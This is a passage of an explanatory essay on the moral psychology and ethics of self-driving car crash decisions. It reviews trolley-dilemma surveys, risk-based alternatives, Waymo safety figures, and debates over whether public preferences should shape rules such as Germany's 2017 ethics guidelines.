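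The time people had to decide also made a difference. In the first study, those with five seconds killed the pedestrian in 22% of cases, and those with 30 seconds did so in 37%. Frank and colleagues excluded a quarter of participants, including anyone in the 30-second group who answered within seven seconds, so the two groups may have differed in more than the time they had. Across the six online studies, the gap between participants answering as passengers and as pedestrians came mainly from rushed answers, and it was not statistically significant among people with more time. The gap persisted in the Danish laboratory, where participants with up to a minute sacrificed pedestrians in 58% of choices as passengers and 43% as pedestrians. Someone buying a car has far longer than a minute, so the rushed answers probably exaggerate how much point of view would matter to a buyer.

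In Düsseldorf, Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021) studied how many lives must be at stake before people will accept sacrificing themselves. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* began with two experiments, with 690 people in total, in which saving one passenger meant killing one, two, five or ten pedestrians. Participants who imagined themselves as the passenger were always the least willing to sacrifice the passenger, and those who imagined themselves as pedestrians were the most willing. But in the experiment that used an online research panel, even most of those in the passenger's position accepted the sacrifice once it would save two or more people.

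In two further experiments, with 700 people, the larger group was in the car. As the number of passengers grew, participants became more willing to kill the lone pedestrian. In the experiment that recruited mainly on campus, this was true even of most participants who imagined themselves as the pedestrian. Participants were less strict than Germany's official ethics guidelines, which say that people outside the car must not be sacrificed to save the passengers who create the risk.

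People may have offered their lives in these surveys because it sounds noble. Mayer and colleagues tested this with 1,380 participants, who all imagined being a pedestrian facing a car with five passengers. One group said directly whether the car should sacrifice the five to save the pedestrian, and 41.0% said yes. The others kept their individual opinions hidden, because they read the same statement together with "I was born in November or December" and reported only whether they agreed with exactly one of the two, or with both or neither.

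If π is the share who want the car to save them and *p* is the share born in those two months, the share answering "both or neither" is

π*p* + (1 − π)(1 − *p*).

The researchers took *p* as 0.158 from German birth records, so they could work out π for the group without knowing any individual's view. They used a second version, with "between January and October" in the birthday statement, to check that people had followed the instructions. The estimate was 40.1%, almost the same as the direct answer.

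The margin of error on the difference is about six or seven points, so the test rules out a large distortion but not a small one. It also covered only pedestrians, not passengers or buyers. Secrecy removes the motive to lie to a researcher, but people can still be mistaken about what they would do.

### Asking buyers to imagine both roles

In *Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), Martin, Kusev and van Schaik thought that the gap between approving of utilitarian cars and wanting to buy one arose because the 2016 surveys showed people only the passenger's side. They gave 300 people an imaginary £50,000 to divide between a utilitarian car, which would swerve to save ten pedestrians, and a self-protective car, which would stay on course to save its passenger. People who read that they were the passenger put about £30,000 towards the self-protective car and £20,000 towards the utilitarian one. Those who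 read that they could be the passenger or one of the ten pedestrians put about £40,000 towards the utilitarian car and £10,000 towards the self-protective one. A repeat with 300 new participants gave similar results. In a third experiment, also with 300 people, the same change of wording reversed which car people were more willing to buy and to ride in, even with a family member in the scene.

The reversal is large, but it may not show that the social dilemma had disappeared. Martin and colleagues describe the odds of being passenger or pedestrian as even, although the scenario gave no odds. A respondent who assumed an equal chance of being any of the 11 people would have put the chance of being a pedestrian at 10 in 11, and could have chosen the utilitarian car out of self-interest alone.

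A real buyer knows they will be a passenger in their own car, so the selfish incentive behind the social dilemma remains. The reworded question is therefore closer to asking how all cars should behave, and people asked about that in 2016 already favoured utilitarian cars. Participants also had to spend the whole budget, so they could not decline both cars. Still, the experiments suggest that reminding people that they walk as well as ride could increase support for a common rule.

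### Choosing between whole cars

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice?*, asked 1,032 Koreans to choose between self-driving cars that differed in whether they protected the driver or pedestrians, who was liable for an accident, the yearly probability of an accident, how far the algorithm was personalised, and the price. Whom the car protected had no significant effect on their choices. A lower accident probability made cars considerably more attractive, and so did making manufacturers or software developers liable instead of drivers.

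On its face this contradicts the 2016 surveys, where the typical rating for likelihood of buying was far lower for the utilitarian car than for the self-protective one. But both results could be true of the same buyer. Choice experiments of this kind assume that people attach some value to each feature and usually pick the car with the higher total. In the standard model, the probability of choosing car A over car B is

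1 / (1 + e^−(*V*ₐ − *V*ᵦ)),

where *V*ₐ and *V*ᵦ are the total values of the two cars. Suppose that a buyer values self-protection at 0.5 and a large cut in accident risk at 2. Between two cars that are otherwise identical, the buyer picks the self-protective one 62% of the time. If the utilitarian car also has the lower accident risk, it leads by 1.5, and the buyer picks it 82% of the time. A direct question about self-protection would detect the preference, but it would not reveal how easily other features can outweigh it.

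Direct questions also draw respondents' attention to the issue being asked about. The 2016 purchase questions followed an imagined scene in which the participant died, while the ethical setting was one of five items in the Korean choice experiment. Vivid scenes can overstate the importance of an item, but choice experiments can understate it because people may overlook an item that is hard to picture.

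The Korean result is consistent with buyers caring whom the car protects. If half of them want a car that protects drivers and the other half want one that protects pedestrians, the average effect is zero. Kim and colleagues found differences of this kind, as men, city dwellers and people on lower incomes were more likely to prefer cars that protect the driver. A car that protects pedestrians also differs from the utilitarian car in the 2016 surveys, which would sacrifice its passenger only to reduce the number of deaths.

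A smaller experiment suggests that the effect of utilitarian programming also depends on the country and the severity of the accident. In *Trust in Moral Machines*, Teychenié, Cloarec and Meyer-Waarden (2026) surveyed 300 people each in the United States, Mexico and China, which they chose to represent the three Moral Machine clusters. The car was either fully autonomous or partly automated with human supervision required, its programming was utilitarian or self-protective, and the accident was mild or severe. In the United States and Mexico, utilitarian programming widened the lead in trust that fully autonomous cars had over partly automated ones when the accident was severe. In China, it widened that lead only when the accident was mild, and it reduced trust when the accident was severe.

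The scenario had eight versions, so each had only about 38 respondents per country, which is few for a pattern that depends on three factors at once. One country also cannot represent a whole cluster, and the Chinese result could reflect local news about self-driving cars as much as culture.

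## Whether trolley dilemmas describe real driving

In most of these surveys, people chose between two outcomes that were both certain. Critics argue that self-driving cars will almost never face such a choice, so the answers provide little evidence about how cars should drive. Frank and colleagues, whose studies used such dilemmas, concede that the dilemmas largely exaggerate the moral decisions a car will make in everyday traffic.

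### Rare crashes and the case for braking

The psychologist Julian De Freitas and colleagues argue in *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* that trolley dilemmas are too contrived to be useful in practice and should not inform engineering or policy. To face a real dilemma, a car would have to be unable to avoid a crash, still able to choose its victim, and able to detect this in time. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts that these conditions occur together. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, summarises Himmelreich's argument that a car slow enough to make a meaningful choice is unlikely to be in a dilemma, while a car fast enough to be in one probably lacks the control to choose.

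Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, points out that current systems also cannot reliably recognise age, gender or social status, and sometimes cannot count the people in front of them. Cars therefore could not act on several of the preferences that the Moral Machine measured.

Swerving has a physical cost too. A tyre has limited grip, and braking and turning both draw on it. If *b* and *t* are the shares of the available grip that a car uses for braking and turning, then roughly

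*b*² + *t*² ≤ 1.

Swerving leaves a car less grip for braking. If it uses 60% of its grip to turn, it has at most √(1 − 0.6²) = 80% left to brake, so a stop that would have taken 12 metres takes 15. *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* (Davnall, 2020) concludes from vehicle dynamics that an emergency stop is the best response in effectively all single-vehicle trolley cases, so the car effectively never faces the dilemma.

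Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, also wants braking to be the default, because a car that leaves the road may roll over or cause another accident. United Nations Regulation R157, on automated lane keeping, already comes close to this. It allows a car to swerve only if doing so is no more dangerous than braking for its occupants and other road users, does not cause another collision, and does not force another vehicle to brake unmanageably hard.

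But braking by default is still a moral choice. In the 2016 scene, braking could not save the ten pedestrians, and R157 appears to forbid swerving into a barrier because that is less safe for the passenger than braking. If so, a car that complies with R157 cannot be utilitarian as the surveys defined it.

The usual reply to the objection that such dilemmas are rare is that software needs a rule for them anyway. Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025), in *All things equal*, note that cars travel billions of miles a year, so lethal cases are bound to occur. They interviewed 46 experts, most of whom develop, test or regulate self-driving cars, about two dilemmas. In one, the car must hit one of two pedestrians. In the other, it must either hit a boulder and kill its occupant or swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian. They then changed the details to see what would shift each expert's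 opinion. Seventeen experts appealed to the number of lives and ten to the rules of the road. Six gave evasive answers, including one who said that the car has more than two options and should decide by how it distributes risk.

Most of these experts evidently found the cases meaningful. But the need for a rule is a weak reason to poll the public about it. If the cases are as rare as the 2016 paper itself stated, a simple rule that is sometimes wrong will cause few deaths.

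### Risk instead of certain death

Even in an emergency, software can only estimate what will happen. In 2016 the transport researcher Noah Goodall called for moving away from trolley problems and toward risk management. That same year, Nyholm and Smids argued in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* that reasoning about risk is categorically different from reasoning about known outcomes. Trolley cases also tend to leave out who caused the danger and whether a manufacturer owes special protection to the passengers in its cars.

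*The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) gives an example of a choice that doesn't arise when outcomes are certain. Anyone who wants to minimise deaths will prefer one certain death to two. But suppose a car must choose between a one-in-two chance of killing one person and a one-in-three chance of killing two. Endangering one person leads to fewer expected deaths (0.5 against 0.67), but endangering two is more likely to leave everyone alive (67% against 50%). Trolley problems have certain outcomes, so answers to them don't settle which of these matters more.

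Keeling replies that trolley cases address a different part of the problem. In the standard theory of decisions under risk, a car should choose the action with the highest expected value,

*p*₁*u*₁ + *p*₂*u*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*u*ₙ,

where each *p* is the probability of an outcome and each *u* is its moral value. Somebody must still decide the values, and simplified cases help by isolating one moral reason at a time. Physicists use the ideal gas law in much the same way, although no real gas is ideal.

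In one of Keeling's cases, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd. A self-driving car could brake and let the crowd die, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing one person and saving the crowd. Keeling thinks the car is morally permitted to brake. If that is right, minimising harm cannot be all that matters, and the difference between killing people and letting them die may also matter.

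This is a good defence of trolley cases as a way to test moral principles, but a weaker defence of the surveys. Keeling concedes that cars could not follow algorithms that take trolley cases as inputs, partly because no car can be certain how many people are involved or who will survive. The voting rule that researchers built from Moral Machine data seems to be an algorithm of this kind. The surveys also record what people chose, but don't show whether someone's youth, for example, is a good reason to save them.

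### The statistical trolley problem

Himmelreich also objects that a trolley case involves an individual choice, whereas a society must agree on how all its cars will behave. Designers set a policy for many situations at once. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan accept that point and base their best reply to the critics on it.

In Inside Science's *The Moral Dilemmas of Self-Driving Cars* (2018), Shariff describes a car positioning itself between a truck and a bicycle lane. If cars always drove slightly closer to the bicycles, they would hit other vehicles slightly less often and cyclists slightly more often. Hardly any single trip would involve a dilemma, but over millions or billions of trips the car's position would affect how many cyclists and how many passengers died. The three researchers call this the statistical trolley problem. The bull bar in the title of their article on it, *The Trolley,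 the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, is a metal frame that protects the front of a car and makes the car more dangerous to pedestrians.

Suppose that a fleet passes between a truck and a cyclist a billion times a year, with these invented results:

| Position in the lane | Cyclists killed | Passengers killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearer the truck | 14 | 31 | 45 |
| In the middle | 20 | 20 | 40 |
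| Nearer the cyclist | 27 | 11 | 38 |

Moving from the middle towards the cyclist raises the cyclist's risk from 20 to 27 in a billion per pass, an increase nobody on the road would notice. A company that counts only total deaths will move the car towards the cyclist, because nine fewer passengers and seven more cyclists die per billion passes. A company that gives a cyclist's death 1.5 times the weight of a passenger's will keep the car in the middle, where the weighted total is 50 instead of 51.5. It might give cyclists more weight because they put other people in less danger than cars do. Even engineers who never discuss ethics have to pick a position, and their choice favours one group or the other.

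The example answers the objection that trolley dilemmas are rare, since it involves no unusual emergency. But it doesn't show that the survey responses apply to everyday driving. A tiny risk spread over many cyclists differs from the certain death of one person the car has singled out, and people may accept one but not the other. Krügel and Uhl point out that everyday driving can also involve a trade-off between how likely a crash is and how many people it would kill.

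### Asking about risk and everyday driving

In December 2021, Krügel and Uhl asked 1,807 people in Germany, a sample representative by age, gender and state, where in its lane a self-driving car should drive. Each person saw one of 29 traffic scenes, in which the car was travelling between two other road users, and chose its position by moving it left or right in 99 steps. Participants read that a collision was very unlikely but would kill everyone involved. The overall risk was lowest in the middle and rose steeply towards either side. In some scenes the participant was riding in the car, and in the others it was empty.

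When the cars on both sides carried one person each, participants kept an empty self-driving car almost exactly in the middle. When one carried more people, they moved the self-driving car away from the fuller one. The shift was about 2.2 steps for each additional person if the self-driving car was empty and 1.6 if they were riding in it. With five people on one side and one on the other, that amounts to about 9 and 6.5 steps, respectively. When riding, participants therefore accepted a slightly higher chance of dying to make a crash with the fuller car less likely.

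The difference between 2.2 and 1.6 was not statistically significant, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out that being aboard halves the shift. In a follow-up, 99 of 108 participants correctly said that the middle was safest for the self-driving car, so probably few people took the risk by mistake. Participants gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one occupant, but that difference could be due to chance.

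Krügel and Uhl suggest that the social dilemma may be milder when people face risks instead of certain death. That is plausible, but they asked the moral question of where the car should drive, and the reluctance in the 2016 surveys was clearest when people were asked about buying. Asking people whether they would buy a car that gave up some of its own safety in this way would be a closer test.

In *Morality on the road*, Pflanzer and colleagues (2025) used a scenario further from the trolley problem, in which a parent hurries a child to school. The 274 philosophers in their analysis read versions in which the parent was caring or abusive, stopped at a yellow light or sped up, and arrived on time or had a minor accident, and rated the parent's conduct from 1 to 10. Caring parents who stopped averaged 7.8, and abusive parents who sped up averaged 2.9. Ratings were almost the same for caring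 parents who sped up (4.6) and abusive parents who stopped (4.7). A second story, about taking a cat to the vet, produced no clear effects.

*Goodness behind a wheel*, a follow-up by Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), suggests that such results depend heavily on how the stories are presented. In the study, 457 ethicists read slightly adapted versions of the two stories or watched them as video clips. The driver's character affected ratings in both formats. Ethicists who watched the clips rated drivers who obeyed the traffic rules 1.7 points higher than drivers who broke them, but ethicists who read the text rated the rule-abiding drivers 1.4 points lower. Character also had the largest effect among 146 students who watched similar scenes on a 360-degree screen.

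All the drivers in these stories were human, and cruelty to a child has no obvious counterpart in software. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that gentle braking or courtesy at intersections could be used instead. The stories also describe what happened rather than what was likely to happen. They are closer to everyday traffic than the Moral Machine was, but designers can't yet use them to decide how a car should drive.

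### What deployed cars show

By 2026 many people had ridden in a self-driving car. Fortune reported in November 2026, in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that Waymo was giving more than half a million driverless rides a week. Over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (Slotkin, 2026) gives earlier Waymo figures, covering more than 220 million miles: 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, 93% fewer pedestrian injuries and 84% fewer cyclist crashes.

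The 0.80 in the earlier arithmetic about regulation was a guess at the share of deaths that self-driving cars would prevent. A figure of that size looks reasonable for injury crashes where Waymo operates, but deaths are harder to measure. At roughly 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, about the recent US average for all roads, human drivers would have had three or four deaths over 270 million miles. That is too few for a precise comparison, and far too few to show the effect of any rule for dilemmas.

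The difficulties that have put self-driving cars in the news look nothing like trolley problems. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, some Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic signals while they waited for remote staff to confirm what to do. Nobody was hurt. In November 2026 California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

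Waymo's passengers don't choose how the car would behave in an unavoidable crash. Many people will evidently use a self-driving car without making that choice. But hiring a car for a short trip is a much smaller commitment than buying one for the family. The number of rides also doesn't show how passengers would react if the company announced that its cars would sacrifice them.

Crash totals also don't show how the cars distribute the remaining risk. Hölzer warns that a system could reduce crashes while shifting danger from its occupants to more vulnerable road users. Pedestrians and cyclists appear much safer around Waymo's cars than around human drivers, but the figures don't show whether a different lane position would have protected more cyclists while putting passengers at somewhat more risk. In the invented example above, all three positions could be far safer than human driving.

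### Whether public preferences should set the rules

Germany's federal ethics commission on automated driving published 20 rules in 2017. Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property in an unavoidable crash. Rule 9 forbids any distinction by personal features such as age or gender. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but under the same rule, programming cars to reduce the number of injuries in general may be justifiable. According to Hölzer, Germany's 2021 Act on Autonomous Driving similarly requires an accident-avoidance system that is designed to avoid and reduce harm, gives human life the highest priority and does not weigh lives by personal characteristics.

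Rule 7 agrees with the strongest preference in the Moral Machine, which was for saving humans over pets. Rule 9 contradicts players' choices on gender, fitness and status, but it matches what most people want when they can ask for equal treatment. It conflicts with public opinion mainly on age, because many people wanted to save the young even when they had that option.

The commission was more hesitant than the public about having cars save the greater number of people. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair report in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (2024) that 81.6% of participants in Bigman and Gray's second study wanted cars to save more lives, even though they could choose equal treatment. Hölzer believes the figures are reversed and that 81.6% chose equal treatment. That seems unlikely, because only 39.7% chose it in the first study, and the second study's wording generally made it less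 popular.

The practical reason to heed people's moral preferences is that they can refuse to use a machine whose ethics they reject, which *The Moral Psychology of AI* calls the "ethical opt-out". Waymo's ridership suggests that people are less likely to opt out while crash policies stay out of view. Furey and Hill (2020) argue in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars* that the Moral Machine itself hinders adoption.

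Bonnefon, whom Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair quote, also makes a democratic case for asking the public. He sees nothing wrong with trusting well-informed specialists like those on the German commission, but he thinks it unfortunate that citizens had no chance to voice their preferences, especially where the specialists disagreed.

The philosopher John Harris rejects the whole exercise, comparing it to deciding whether the world is flat by asking people which answer they would prefer. He also objects that the law does not let people kill the innocent out of necessity, and cites the English case of two shipwrecked sailors who faced murder charges for killing and eating their cabin boy.

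Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair answer that democracies can change their laws, and that legislators who set a general rule in advance are not in the position of desperate sailors. They add that research has not shown philosophers' moral intuitions to be more reliable than other people's. That is a fair reply to anyone who would leave the matter to experts alone, but it does not show that the majority is right. They accept that majorities need limits. If 70% of a population were elderly and voted for cars to save the elderly, they say, the vote should not settle the matter.

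Hölzer discusses a compromise from a later book by Paulo and Kirchmair. The better a policy fits both public preferences and established moral theories, the more support it has, and human rights break ties. Public preferences about age are divided. Utilitarians would tend to favour the young, while Kantians, who hold that all persons have equal dignity, would forbid distinguishing by age. The right to equality then breaks the tie in favour of ignoring age, as German law does. Hölzer doubts that human rights add an independent reason here, since some of the moral theories already forbid discrimination.

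The Moral Machine researchers did not ask policymakers to follow the majority. Public preferences are most useful where rights and moral theories allow a range of acceptable answers, such as how much extra weight to give a cyclist's safety. The Moral Machine included no questions about that, and Krügel and Uhl asked about it in only one country.
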